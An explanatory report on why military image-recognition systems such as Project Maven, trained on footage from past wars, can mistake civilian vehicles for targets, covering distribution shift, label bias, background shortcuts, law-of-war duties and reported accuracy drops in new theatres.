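# How military image recognition trained on past wars mistakes civilian vehicles for targets, and how to test for it

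## What does a military vehicle detector do, and when has it failed?

Automatic target recognition is software that finds objects of military interest in sensor data and assigns each a class, such as "tank" or "truck". Current versions rely on computer vision, using neural networks that learn from images in which people have marked and named the objects. Armed forces run these networks on drone video and satellite pictures, largely because their cameras record far more than their analysts can watch. If fighters drove most of the pickup trucks in the footage of one war, a network trained on that footage may mark a farmer's pickup as military in the next. Engineers use the term "distribution shift" for such a difference between a model's training data and the data it processes in use. No public case documents the whole sequence from old footage to a flagged civilian vehicle to an attack, so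 most of the evidence concerns one step at a time.

The best-known programme of this kind is Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in April 2017. The Department of Defense's founding memo, *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), set up a team to automate part of the analysis of drone video in the campaign against Islamic State. Air University's *Project Maven Industry Day Pursues Artificial Intelligence for DoD Challenges* says this video came from counterinsurgency and counterterrorism operations. In the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the team, said its immediate focus was 38 classes of object and that AI would not be selecting targets "any time soon". Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that the first algorithm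 reached the Middle East in December 2017, to process video from ScanEagle reconnaissance drones. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, adds that the programme first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. Maven's detections now feed Maven Smart System, a wider targeting platform built mainly by the data company Palantir. Every US combatant command, the headquarters that run American operations, uses that platform, according to the journalist Katrina Manson in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*.

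### From image to nomination

A military vehicle detector is a model that draws boxes around objects in an image and classifies them. Given a frame of drone video, it returns a list in which each entry has the corners of a box, a class, and a confidence score between 0 and 1. For example, one entry might be a small box beside a road, with the class "technical" (a civilian pickup that fighters have fitted with a weapon) and a score of 0.62. The detector assigns each object a class from a fixed set that its builders chose beforehand. If an object matches none of them, the detector may leave it out or give it the class it most resembles.

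A detector's confidence can be much higher than its accuracy, so a score of 0.62 does not necessarily mean a 62 per cent chance that the vehicle is a technical. Air Force Major General Daniel Simpson described a target-recognition model that was trained to recognise a missile from one angle and then shown the same missile from another. According to *How Silicon Valley Is Helping the Pentagon Automate Finding Targets*, it identified the missile correctly 25 per cent of the time, while its confidence was 90 per cent. Simpson blamed the training data.

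The system then applies a threshold, the confidence score above which a detection appears on screen or leads to action. The box by the road stays if the threshold is 0.5 but disappears if it is 0.8, in which case nobody looks at it. A system may also apply a location filter, which uses the drone's position, height and camera angle to work out where each box lies on the ground. The filter drops any box outside the search area, the bounded piece of ground in which the system is meant to look. Because it checks only location, it doesn't remove mistaken boxes inside the boundary. It also doesn't help if the operators have drawn the boundary wrongly or left the filter off.

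The remaining detections go to a person. In Maven Smart System, potential targets appear inside yellow boxes on the user's screen, and human analysts remain responsible for checking the labels, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, a user then selects a detected target in the same interface, compares the available weapons by time to strike, distance and fuel, orders the strike, and watches the result.

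Nomination is the step between the yellow box and the strike, when someone puts a detected object forward as a possible target for attack. US doctrine, in the Department of Defense's *JP 3-60* (2018), defines a target as an entity or object that "performs a function for the adversary". Under this doctrine, the nominating unit supplies the reasoning that links the target to the effect the commander wants. A detector outputs only an object's class and location, so a person has to infer its function.

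Mistakes in identification can also carry over into the legal review, because identification comes first. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024) studied the exercises in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed Maven Smart System. Soldiers practised finding potential targets, identifying and locating them, filtering out the unlawful ones, ranking the rest, assigning them to firing units and firing. If a farmer's pickup is misidentified as an armed "technical", that label may reach the lawyer or commander uncorrected unless somebody checks the image again.

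There may be little time for that. Probasco reports that the corps matched the performance of a celebrated targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with roughly 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Army leaders hope to reach a thousand decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. If 20 people shared that load evenly, each decision would get 72 seconds. Actual operations have also sped up. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026) cites an official of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has produced computer-vision models for Maven. According to the official, computer vision raised the pace of targeting from fewer than 100 targets a day to 1,000, and adding a large language model raised it to 5,000.

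### Counting the errors

A detector raises a false alarm when it reports a military target where there is only a civilian vehicle or nothing at all. Its false-alarm rate is the share of civilian vehicles in view that it reports as military. Recall is the share of military vehicles present that it reports, and precision is the share of the targets it reports that really are military.

The table below uses invented counts for a drone that flies over 1,000 vehicles, 50 military and 950 civilian. It assumes that every box the detector draws is around a real vehicle. Both columns describe the same detector on the same flight.

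| | Threshold 0.8 | Threshold 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Military vehicles reported | 35 | 45 |
| Military vehicles missed | 15 | 5 |
| Civilian vehicles reported as military | 19 | 95 |
| Civilian vehicles not reported | 931 | 855 |
| Recall | 35 of 50 = 70% | 45 of 50 = 90% |
| False-alarm rate | 19 of 950 = 2% | 95 of 950 = 10% |
| Precision | 35 of 54 = 65% | 45 of 140 = 32% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5, without changing the network, finds ten more military vehicles but also flags 76 more civilian ones. A commander whose troops might meet the missed gun trucks has good reason to prefer the lower setting, and can defend it by pointing out that a person checks every box. But that person now has to check 140 boxes instead of 54, and about two in three are wrong, up from about one in three.

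At the higher threshold in the table, the false-alarm rate is only 2 per cent, yet more than a third of the reported targets are civilian vehicles, because civilian vehicles are so much more common. Overall accuracy, the share of all vehicles that the detector sorts correctly, is even more misleading. It is 96.6 per cent at the higher threshold and 90 per cent at the lower, but a detector that never reported anything would score 95 per cent. A claim about a detector's accuracy therefore means little unless it includes the threshold and the mix of military and civilian vehicles.

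### Why vehicles are hard

Few civilian vehicles look like tanks, but from above, a pickup carrying a heavy machine gun can differ by only a few pixels from one carrying a family or produce. In the sharpest commercial satellite images, each pixel covers about 30 centimetres of ground. A common pickup, about 5.3 metres long and 1.9 metres wide, therefore measures about 18 pixels by 6. A heavy machine gun 1.6 metres long is about five pixels long and less than one wide, as is a pipe of similar size. Drone cameras usually capture more detail. At 10 centimetres per pixel, the gun is 16 pixels long but still only one or two wide, and dust, shadow or a slanting view can hide it.

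A better camera helps a detector tell a gun from a pipe, but no resolution is high enough to tell a fighter's unarmed pickup from a farmer's when they are the same make, colour and year. The trucks differ only in who is driving and why.

Steckler similarly thinks that computer vision works reasonably well for predefined categories of military equipment, but that judgements that depend on context, such as telling a combatant from a noncombatant or a working vehicle from a wrecked one, need more sophisticated models. The best detectors that run on small onboard computers also perform roughly 30 per cent worse than their laboratory versions. Probasco writes that soldiers in the 18th Airborne Corps noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather shifted and worked with the developers to improve it. That improvement depended on users who noticed the decline and could reach the developers.

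### Three kinds of error

A civilian vehicle can end up on a target list because of an error in its classification, in the inference about its use, or in its recorded location. These errors require different tests.

The simplest mistake is a wrong class, such as labelling a pickup full of irrigation pipe as a technical (a pickup with a mounted weapon). Anyone with correctly labelled images can find this mistake by comparing the labels with the detector's output, and the measures in the table include it.

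A detector can classify a vehicle correctly and the vehicle can still be attacked because of a wrong inference about its use. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine other civilians, seven of them children, after he had loaded water jugs into his car. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* reports that the US military had mistaken the jugs for explosives. A detector that labelled the vehicle as a car would have been correct. It is not known whether software helped choose that target, but Shabibi reports that Maven did detect the vehicle in a disputed 2019 attack in Syria. A detector's accuracy figures cannot reveal this kind of error, because it occurs after detection.

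An error can also occur when the detector labels a vehicle correctly. The vehicle may be an army truck outside the search area, perhaps across a border in the depot of a force that has no part in the war. Or a real target's details may be attached to somebody else's vehicle. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, from the US research organisation CNA, draws on about 2,000 real incidents that CNA has analysed. It uses the term misassociation for cases in which forces wrongly attribute information about a valid target to civilians. In one such case, during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a pilot connected information about a threat with the wrong location and hit civilians and friendly troops. Testing for these errors means checking coordinates and boundaries as well as labels.

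CNA's other category, misperception, covers civilians who seem threatening because of their appearance or behaviour, so it includes mistakes about both class and use. Nearly all of this evidence concerns human judgement. CNA (2018) found that misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. The examples include a helicopter crew that took aim at a convoy carrying women and children because the crew believed they were preventing an attack. Since people confuse civilian vehicles with military ones even without software, a fair evaluation of a detector has to compare it with the analysts it assists and check whether the two make the same mistakes.

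### What the law of war requires

The main treaty rules are in *Additional Protocol I of 1977* to the Geneva Conventions, published by the International Committee of the Red Cross. Article 48 sets out the duty of distinction, which requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives at all times, and to direct operations only against military objectives. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances of the time. A tank meets the first condition by its nature, but an ordinary pickup usually meets it, if at all, through its use, which the detector's class label does not show.

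Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the objective is military, and to cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that it is not. These duties fall on people, whatever software they use. Whether looking at a detector's yellow box is enough would depend on what else was feasible in the time available, such as watching a few more minutes of video or checking a second sensor.

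The Protocol has two rules for cases of doubt. Under Article 50, a person whose status is in doubt counts as a civilian, which protects the people in the truck. Under Article 52, an object "normally dedicated to civilian purposes" is presumed not to be in military use. The article lists places of worship, houses and schools as examples, but not vehicles. The words "such as" leave room for them, though a commander could argue that a pickup popular with fighters is not normally civilian in that particular war. The Protocol doesn't put a number on doubt or give guidance on where to set a threshold, so a score of 0.62 has no legal meaning of its own.

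The United States signed Protocol I on 12 December 1977 but never ratified it, while 175 states had done so by June 2025, according to the Wikipedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions*. Just Security nevertheless holds the United States to Article 57 and the corresponding customary law. Only the customary law can support that argument, because it binds states regardless of which treaties they have ratified.

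## Why does a detector trained on an old war flag civilian vehicles?

Suppose a contractor builds a detector from drone footage of a desert war in which fighters drove most of the pickups. Annotators draw a box around each vehicle of interest and label its class. Training adjusts the network's weights, the millions of numbers that determine its output, until its boxes and classes match the annotators' as closely as possible. The annotators record what they decided about a pickup but not why, so the network learns to rely on whatever in the pictures went with the label, which may be a gun on the truck bed or the sand under the wheels. Years later an army flies the detector over farmland where nearly every pickup belongs to a farmer. The desert is the training theatre, the region and war that supplied the images, and the farmland is the operating theatre, where the army uses the system.

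### How the two theatres can differ

Let x be the image of a vehicle and y its true class, here "hostile" or "civilian". The training examples come from a probability distribution P(x, y), which describes how often each combination of image and class occurs in the training theatre. In use, the detector receives images from another distribution, Q(x, y). In this notation, distribution shift means that P and Q differ. Either one can be written as a product in two ways:

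P(x, y) = P(x) P(y | x) = P(y) P(x | y)

*Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification under Structural Covariate Shift* (Damke and Hüllermeier, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of shift according to which of four factors changes. P(x) is the mix of images, and P(y | x) is the chance that a vehicle with a given appearance belongs to a given class. P(y) is the share of each class, and P(x | y) is the range of images that each class produces.

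In covariate shift, the images change but P(y | x) does not. Pickups that stood on sand in summer now stand on wet grass in winter, the drone films from a steeper angle, or an infrared sensor replaces a colour camera. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime pictures that has to work at night. A perfect model would cope, because the right answer for each image stays the same. But *Shift Happens* (Heiser, Allikivi and Kull, 2021) points out that real models can still get worse. They have learned only an approximate rule, which may be poor for images unlike those in training.

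Prior probability shift is a change in how common each class is, without a change in how each class looks. For example, the fighters may have left a desert where farmers still live, while the desert and the trucks look the same as before. Damke and Hüllermeier compare this to a medical study that recruits fixed numbers of sick and healthy people, even though sick people are much rarer in the general population.

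Concept shift is a change in what a given appearance means. In the desert war, a pickup with a long, narrow object in its bed was usually a gun truck, but over the farmland it is usually carrying irrigation pipe. If the camera is too coarse to separate a gun from a pipe, two images can be identical but have different correct labels. Heiser and colleagues consider concept shift hard to correct because the relationship between image and class has changed in an unknown way. A move from one war to another is likely to involve all three kinds of shift at once.

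### When nine pickups in ten are hostile

A change in the share of vehicles that are hostile can alone make a detector flag many civilian ones. Suppose that 90 per cent of the pickups in the training set are labelled "hostile", and that they look the same as the rest. The usual training objectives reward scores that match the frequencies in the training data, so the network learns to give every pickup a score of 0.9. If it is then used where only 1 per cent of pickups are hostile, it still gives every pickup 0.9, and 99 of every 100 it flags are civilian.

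Now suppose the images do contain a clue, a long object visible in the bed of 60 per cent of hostile pickups and 5 per cent of civilian ones in both theatres. Among 1,000 training pickups, 540 hostile and 5 civilian ones show the object, so a pickup with it scores 540/545, or 0.99. The other 360 hostile and 95 civilian pickups don't show it, so a pickup without it scores 0.79. Among 10,000 pickups in the operating theatre, 60 hostile and 495 civilian ones show the object.

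| | Long object visible | No long object |
|---|---|---|
| Score the network learns | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Chance of being hostile in the training data | 99% | 79% |
| Chance of being hostile in the operating theatre | 11% | 0.4% |

At a threshold of 0.5, the detector flags all 10,000 pickups, including those with empty beds. At 0.8 it flags 555, of which 495 are civilian. It still flags 60 per cent of the hostile pickups and 5 per cent of the civilian ones at this higher threshold, but its precision has fallen from 99 per cent to 11 per cent because there are now so many more civilian pickups.

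Anyone who knows the new class shares can correct the scores. The method, which Heiser and colleagues describe, follows from Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It multiplies the score for each class by that class's new share divided by its old share, and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. For an original "hostile" score s, the corrected score is:

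s × (0.01/0.90) ÷ [s × (0.01/0.90) + (1 − s) × (0.99/0.10)]

This correction lowers a score of 0.9 to 0.01 and a score of 0.99 to roughly 0.1. The original score would have to be about 0.999 for the corrected score to reach even 0.5. The difficulty is knowing the new shares. Heiser and colleagues have in mind cases such as a hospital in a country that keeps records of how common a disease is, but an army entering a new district has no register of fighters' trucks. A rough estimate would often still help, since they usually found some improvement in experiments where they knew the shares only approximately. The formula also assumes that each class looks the same in both theatres, so it doesn't correct for errors caused by mud, snow or irrigation pipe.

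Hostile trucks may not have made up 90 per cent of the pickups in the earlier war either. Analysts search footage for threats, and annotators label what the analysts found. If they labelled every gun truck but only a handful of the farm trucks that drove past, 90 per cent of the pickups in the training set would be hostile even though most pickups in the desert were civilian. A detector trained on that set would raise too many false alarms from the start, even in the place where the footage was filmed.

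### Few civilian vehicles to learn from

Armed forces rarely publish their training data. Just Security says that much of the available battlefield data, from the wars after 2001 and from Ukraine, consists of combat engagements and lawful targets at the front. It says the civilian environment appears to be missing from military training sets or treated as background noise. Public research datasets can't show whether military sets have this gap, but several of the public ones do.

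In *Beyond Benchmarks*, Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues (2026) used public photographs that their Dutch research institute, TNO, had sorted into 18 classes. The classes cover tanks, armoured carriers, reconnaissance vehicles, self-propelled guns and one class of military truck. Each has about 50 images, and none is civilian. *Self-Supervised Real-Time Tracking of Military Vehicles in Low-FPS UAV Footage* (2025) draws on combat drone videos from Telegram, X and YouTube. Its three classes are heavily armoured vehicles, trucks, and lightly armoured or unarmoured vehicles, which include "militarized cars". A farmer's pickup looks much like a militarised car but has no correct class in this scheme.

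Adding one civilian class may not be enough. *AutoDetect* (2025), a study of sabotaged training data, built a set of 1,456 images with three classes: civilian car, military truck and military tank. A civilian lorry fits none of these, and the nearest match is arguably "military truck". *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) included cars, buses, tanks and trucks, but merged them into one vehicle class to test detectors from civilian research. A detector can do well on that test without being able to tell a bus from a tank.

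These choices are understandable. Researchers don't need images of farm vehicles to study how to tell a T-72 from a Leopard 2, and images of military vehicles are so scarce that researchers spend their effort on those. TNO also used a more realistic dataset of military and civilian vehicles, which a European project filmed in France and Norway. But a detector can learn to distinguish a technical from a farm pickup only if its training images include plenty of both.

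### Labels from the earlier war

Even a training set with plenty of civilian vehicles can have the wrong labels on them. An analyst who labeled a pickup hostile may have relied on a radio intercept, an hour of earlier video or an informant, none of which appears in the image. The network gets only the image and the label, so it learns which images tended to get which label.

How well this carries over to another war depends on what the class describes. A second annotator can check the label "pickup with a mounted gun" if the image is sharp enough. "Hostile vehicle" describes a role, and the evidence for it is in the old intelligence files, not in the image. If fighters in the desert favoured white pickups of a certain make, analysts there had some reason to suspect such trucks. A network trained on their labels would also flag those trucks in a region where that make is the cheapest farm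 vehicle.

The analysts will also have made mistakes. As CNA's research showed, US forces in Afghanistan often misidentified civilians, and some of those errors very likely ended up in the labels on archived footage. Suppose 20 of every 100 pickups labelled "hostile" were civilian. A network that reproduced the labels perfectly would score 100 per cent precision on test images from the same archive, although a fifth of the pickups it reported as hostile would be civilian. Adding more footage labelled the same way would not reveal the problem. Somebody would have to find out who had been driving. Even when an inquiry establishes that a strike hit civilians, the label on the old video stays wrong unless someone corrects it.

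Blanchard and Bruun, of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, write that bias in military AI comes from society, from data processing and algorithm development, and from use. An analyst's assumptions about who drives a pickup can come from society and enter the software during data processing or development. ICRC's *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025) summarises a later SIPRI study, based on expert interviews and a workshop, and warns that a biased system might treat civilians and their property as threats, or miss them entirely. These are expert judgements about a risk, and the share of wrong labels in the footage used to train Maven, or any comparable programme, is not public.

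### Vehicles that fit no class

In a typical design, the last stage of a detector's network turns its raw results into one number per class, and these numbers add up to 1. If the classes are tank, artillery, technical, military truck and background, the full 1 is divided among those five even when the 
vehicle is of some other kind. *Dropout Sampling for Robust Object Detection in Open-Set Conditions* (2017) explains that because the network can only assign objects to known classes, it often assigns an unknown object to one of them with high confidence.

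Training treats anything without a box as background, so if farm pickups drove through the old footage and nobody labelled them, the network learned to ignore them. The lack of a civilian class may therefore do little harm when civilian vehicles appeared in the training images. The greater danger comes from vehicles that never appeared, such as a make that nobody sold in that country, or a pickup with a livestock cage or a water tank on the back, because no training example taught the network to treat them as background.

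Whether the network mislabels such a vehicle or ignores it depends partly on how familiar the vehicle looks. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) tested several common detectors on objects outside their class lists. Some were trained on 20 everyday classes, including dog, cat and horse, and then shown foxes, bears and zebras, as well as objects unlike any of those classes. The detectors ignored most of the unknown objects, particularly the least familiar ones. They were more likely to locate objects that resembled a known class and to give them a known label.

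If military detectors behave in the same way, they will tend to miss a combine harvester but mistake a civilian pickup for a technical (a pickup with a mounted weapon). The civilian vehicles most at risk are look-alikes, which resemble a military target in the imagery used. Russian forces in Ukraine have painted zebra stripes on military trucks, apparently counting on the opposite error, in which a detector misses a military vehicle. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (UT Austin Radionavigation Lab, 2026) quotes the engineer Todd Humphreys as saying that a model may fail to recognise such a truck because its training data are unlikely to contain one.

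### Shortcuts

A shortcut is a feature that correlates with the label in the training data but doesn't make the label correct. In the desert footage, sand might be a shortcut if the annotators labelled gun trucks on open desert and civilian cars in towns. Other shortcuts might be a loaded truck bed or regular spacing between vehicles, which both military and aid convoys keep.

Surroundings can help a model recognize an object, and people use them too. *Context in object detection* (2025), a literature review, describes how the rest of a car helps a viewer identify a partly hidden wheel. But a model that relies on surroundings can make mistakes when they change. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, give the example of a cheetah photographed after a snowfall in South Africa, which a model could mistake for a snow leopard.

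Sand and convoy spacing are only plausible examples of possible shortcuts. The best measurements of shortcuts in military vehicle recognition come from synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture of the ground from radio echoes. For decades researchers have tested recognition software on MSTAR, a set of these radar images that the US military released in the 1990s. It shows ten types of vehicle, mostly armoured, each in the centre of a small picture and surrounded by grass. Good networks now identify the vehicle correctly in about 99 per cent of the images.

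Recognition networks can also identify most vehicles in radar pictures with the vehicle removed. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the middle of every picture, leaving a frame of grass 16 pixels wide, and trained a network on what remained. It identified the vehicle correctly 73.3 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Researchers had suspected that networks could do this since 2004 and 2005, when Schumacher and colleagues showed that several recognition methods owed their high scores to background shared by the training and test pictures. In 2018 Zhou and colleagues achieved more than 40 per cent accuracy from the background alone.

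A network that can use the background might still prefer the vehicle, so Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured what networks trained on whole pictures rely on. They divided each picture into the target, its radar shadow and the surrounding clutter, and used the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit among players who produced a result together. Let v be the network's score for the correct class when only the listed regions are visible and noise replaces the rest. With c for clutter, t for target and s for shadow, the credit due to clutter is:

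⅓[v(c) − v(none)] + ⅙[v(c, t) − v(t)] + ⅙[v(c, s) − v(s)] + ⅓[v(c, t, s) − v(t, s)]

Each bracket is the gain from adding the clutter to some combination of the other regions, and the weights make the sum an average over every order in which the three regions could be added. Across eight networks, clutter accounted for between 27 and 50 per cent of the total, and in four of them it contributed more than the vehicle did. All eight scored between 92 and 99 per cent on the standard test, so the test did not reveal how much each network relied on clutter.

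Li and colleagues found that the brightness of a vehicle relative to its surroundings varied by vehicle type, in nearly the same pattern in the training and test pictures, so the background could help a network identify a tank. When they randomised this ratio, the networks relied less on clutter (the radar echoes from the background), but the larger ones could still use its texture. The height and moisture of vegetation affect these echoes, so small differences between the spots where the vehicles stood could have made their backgrounds distinguishable. This last explanation is a guess, because the details of how the US military collected the pictures are not public.

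Shaya reports that when Belloni and colleagues removed the clutter from the test pictures, a trained network's score fell from 98 per cent to 33 per cent. But when Shaya trained a network on pictures of the vehicle alone, it reached 98.5 per cent. The vehicle evidently contains enough information to identify it, but a network trained only on pictures that also include the grass may not learn to identify the vehicle without it. Some of the drop Belloni found may also have come from the blanked-out area itself, which was not in that network's training pictures.

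Newer data have not removed the problem. *ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than half of studies in this field still use MSTAR, and offers a replacement with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. Shaya repeated the blanking experiment on the new dataset and got 63.3 per cent accuracy from the background alone, against 2.5 per cent for guessing. A control that showed the network only the position of the blanked square scored 5.2 per cent, so position explains little of that result. Shaya then trained networks on scenes of sandstone and bare soil and tested them on scenes of factories, city streets and woodland. Accuracy was 22.8 per cent with the whole picture and rose to 30.8 per cent with the background hidden, so the background, which had helped in the old scenes, was causing errors in the new ones.

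The viewing angle can become a shortcut too. In another of Shaya's experiments, a network learned 30 vehicle types from two heights and another ten from only one. When tested on those ten from the other height, it usually mistook them for one of the 30. When the two heights were furthest apart, it made this mistake on 89.5 per cent of the pictures, compared with 75 per cent for a network guessing at random. Shaya suggests that the network treated the view itself as a sign that the vehicle was one of the 30. Similarly, if a drone in an old war filmed technicals from high altitude and civilian traffic from low altitude, a detector trained on that footage could mistake a farmer's pickup for a technical just because it was filmed from high altitude.

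None of these experiments measured how often a network mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one. MSTAR's task is to tell ten known types apart, and every vehicle in ATRNet-STAR is civilian. Radar pictures also lack the colour and fine detail of drone video, so the percentages may not apply to video. But training works the same way on both, and if the test pictures came from the same scenes as the training pictures, a high test score would hide a shortcut in video just as it did in radar.

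### The tank that may never have fooled a network

Writers on AI often explain shortcuts with an older story. In the usual version, the US Army trained a neural network to spot tanks among trees. The network correctly sorted every photograph in a batch it had not seen during training, but failed on a new set. Someone eventually noticed that all the tank pictures had been taken on sunny days and all the pictures of empty woods on cloudy ones, so the network had learned to distinguish sunny weather from cloudy weather.

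This story is an unconfirmed legend. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an essay that collects many retellings, found no original report and concludes that the incident probably never happened. The versions differ on whether the clue was the weather, the time of day or how the film was developed, and on whose tanks they were. The earliest full printed account in the essay is from 1992, when Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus introduced the story as a "legend". Hubert Dreyfus retold it in a book that same year without calling it a legend.

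The story probably began with a remark from the early 1960s. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin recalled attending a talk about a network that detected tanks, and telling the speaker that it had only learned to separate a bright picture from a dim one. Nobody has produced evidence that he was right. The essay tentatively links the talk to a project by Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, whose team was already working on ways to remove overall brightness from its photographs. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 29* also calls the story "potentially apocryphal". The essay recommends using real examples of biased data instead. MSTAR is one such example, and it includes tanks.

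### Did the car-bomb years leave a pattern behind?

The best-known attempt to link old training data to recent civilian deaths is an April 2026 article in Just Security. According to the article, Project Maven designed its software to counter car bombs, and Maven and similar systems could search surveillance video for activity resembling past car-bomb attacks. Car bombs have been rare in recent conflicts, but the article argues that if models still contain "buried weights from old data", they may suggest the wrong targets without warning. It cites the strikes in Kabul in 2021 and southern Lebanon in 2023, both of which came after people loaded water jugs into a car.

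This is a coherent account of how such an error could arise. In footage that analysts had selected because a bomb was involved, people loading heavy containers into a car would usually be preparing an attack, whereas in ordinary life they are usually carrying water or shopping. If a model learned to associate such loading with attacks, its errors would come from both a skewed training set and a shortcut.

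The link to the two strikes is conjecture, as the article largely concedes. It says it is "impossible to know" how the forces selected the targets, and calls a match with a car-bomb template a "very real possibility". It also reports that the Pentagon's inspector general cited confirmation bias in the Kabul case, and people are prone to that even without software. Israel carried out the Lebanon strike, and the article gives no evidence that it was using a model trained on American footage. The article mentions a partnership between Israel and Palantir, but says it came later.

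The claim about Maven's purpose also needs care, because in 2017 its chief described an immediate focus on 38 classes of object, a broader task than finding car bombs. That task is also simpler in one respect. A detector that examines one frame at a time can find a car, a person and perhaps a container, but recognising that somebody is loading the car takes software that compares frames over time. Just Security says Maven could do this. If it could not, the suspicion about the jugs must have come from the people watching the video.

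"Buried weights" is also a loose description. A network has no separate store of old memories, because all its weights help produce its present output, but a response it learned from old footage can survive retraining. Retraining changes the weights to reduce errors on the new footage. If nobody in that footage loads a car, an old response to loading causes no errors, so retraining does not directly correct it. The response may still disappear as a side effect, since networks often lose earlier abilities when they learn new material. Whether it survives in any system now in use depends on whether the developers reused the old weights or footage, which they have not made public.

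## How much accuracy is lost when the place, angle or vehicles change?

Military recognition models that did well on familiar images have fallen to between 10 and 30 per cent accuracy after a change of camera angle, landscape or season. Almost all of these figures come from an officer's remarks or a journalist's sources, who rarely gave the number of images, the threshold or the definition of a correct answer. The figures are therefore good evidence that accuracy falls, but the size of the drop is uncertain. Most of them also don't separate missed targets from false alarms, so we can't use them to tell how often a detector in a new place mistakes a farmer's pickup for a technical.

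### A missile seen from above

In an Air Force test that Major General Daniel Simpson disclosed in 2021, the viewing angle, the sensor and the number of missiles all changed together. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an article in Defense One, the experimental program performed well when its sensor viewed one surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. When the testers switched to a second sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead, accuracy fell to "maybe about 25 percent", while the program's confidence was 90 percent.

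Judging by the program's confidence, about 10 of every 100 answers should have been wrong, but about 75 were. A higher confidence threshold might not have helped much, since the program gave high confidence to its wrong answers too.

Since the angle, the sensor and the number of missiles all changed at once, the test can't show how much each contributed. An engineer could find out by changing one at a time, for example by filming the single missile from overhead with the first sensor. Simpson also gave no score for the first stage, no number of images and no breakdown of the errors. The breakdown matters because mistaking a fuel lorry for a missile endangers the lorry's driver, while overlooking a missile does not.

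The researcher Missy Cummings, a former Navy aviator, calls an algorithm "brittle" if it cannot adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. Training on too many images from one viewpoint can make an algorithm brittle, and military archives tend to have this imbalance. A force may have many overhead images but very few from other angles, because the other angles were not useful on the battlefield.

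### Maven against soldiers

The best-known comparison between Maven and people comes from a 2024 Bloomberg report. *NYT: Project Maven AI Having Mixed Results on Ukraine's Battlefields* (York, 2024) relays its main findings that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, while Maven did so about 60 per cent of the time, and only 30 per cent in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the same overall figures but applies them to "objects", not just tanks. It adds that the people were analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps, and that Maven's training data emphasised deserts.

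Accounts differ on where the worst results occurred. Newswav's *'We want to use it for everything'* reports that accuracy can drop below 30 per cent in desert terrain such as western Iraq, where weather can abruptly change the landscape. York's account seems more likely to describe the typical case, since a model trained mainly on deserts should do better there than in snow. Katrina Manson, who wrote the Bloomberg story, has since described failures in Ukrainian snow as well.

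Identifying a tank 84 per cent of the time most naturally means recall, the share of real tanks that are recognised. Shown 100 tanks, the soldiers would recognise 84, Maven 60, and Maven in snow 30. On this reading, the figures don't measure how often either mistook a tractor or lorry for a tank, and a detector that called every vehicle a tank would score 100 per cent.

There is also no human score for snow. Snow can cover a tank's outline and hide its tracks, so the soldiers may have done worse too. The closer they stayed to 84 per cent, the more of Maven's loss would be due to the model rather than to pictures that are hard for anyone.

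Manson told The Wire China that the Maven team found it hard to say whether algorithms were better or worse than people, partly because they had no baseline for human performance. They also thought the comparison unfair, because software could search far more ground than any analyst and pass on what it found for checking. *Point, click, destroy* (2026), The Economist's review of Manson's book *Project Maven*, describes a case in which the software did better. Just before a drone strike, an analyst noticed a shepherd who had walked into view 40 seconds earlier. When the team ran Maven on the same video, it detected him in less than a second. This is a single clip of a person in the open, but it shows how a less accurate system could still protect a civilian whom a tired analyst would miss.

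### From Afghanistan to the Philippines and Ukraine

Maven raised many false alarms early on. The Economist's review recounts that its algorithms labelled clouds as flying school buses in Somalia in 2017, and mistook trees for people and rocks for buildings in Afghanistan the next year. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), another review of the book, reports that more than half of Maven's early detections were incorrect, which means its precision was below 50 per cent. During one live raid, however, an algorithm spotted somebody hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had all missed.

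The software improved, but it performed much worse in a new place. Models with a 70 per cent success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30 per cent in the Philippines, according to The Economist's review, and Manson put the Philippine figure at "30 percent accuracy or lower" in the interview. Neither account defines success. Manson explained that the objects were different and the background was largely green. The review mentions people walking in front of thick jungle instead of dusty yellow ground, so the figures may describe the detection of people at least as much as vehicles.

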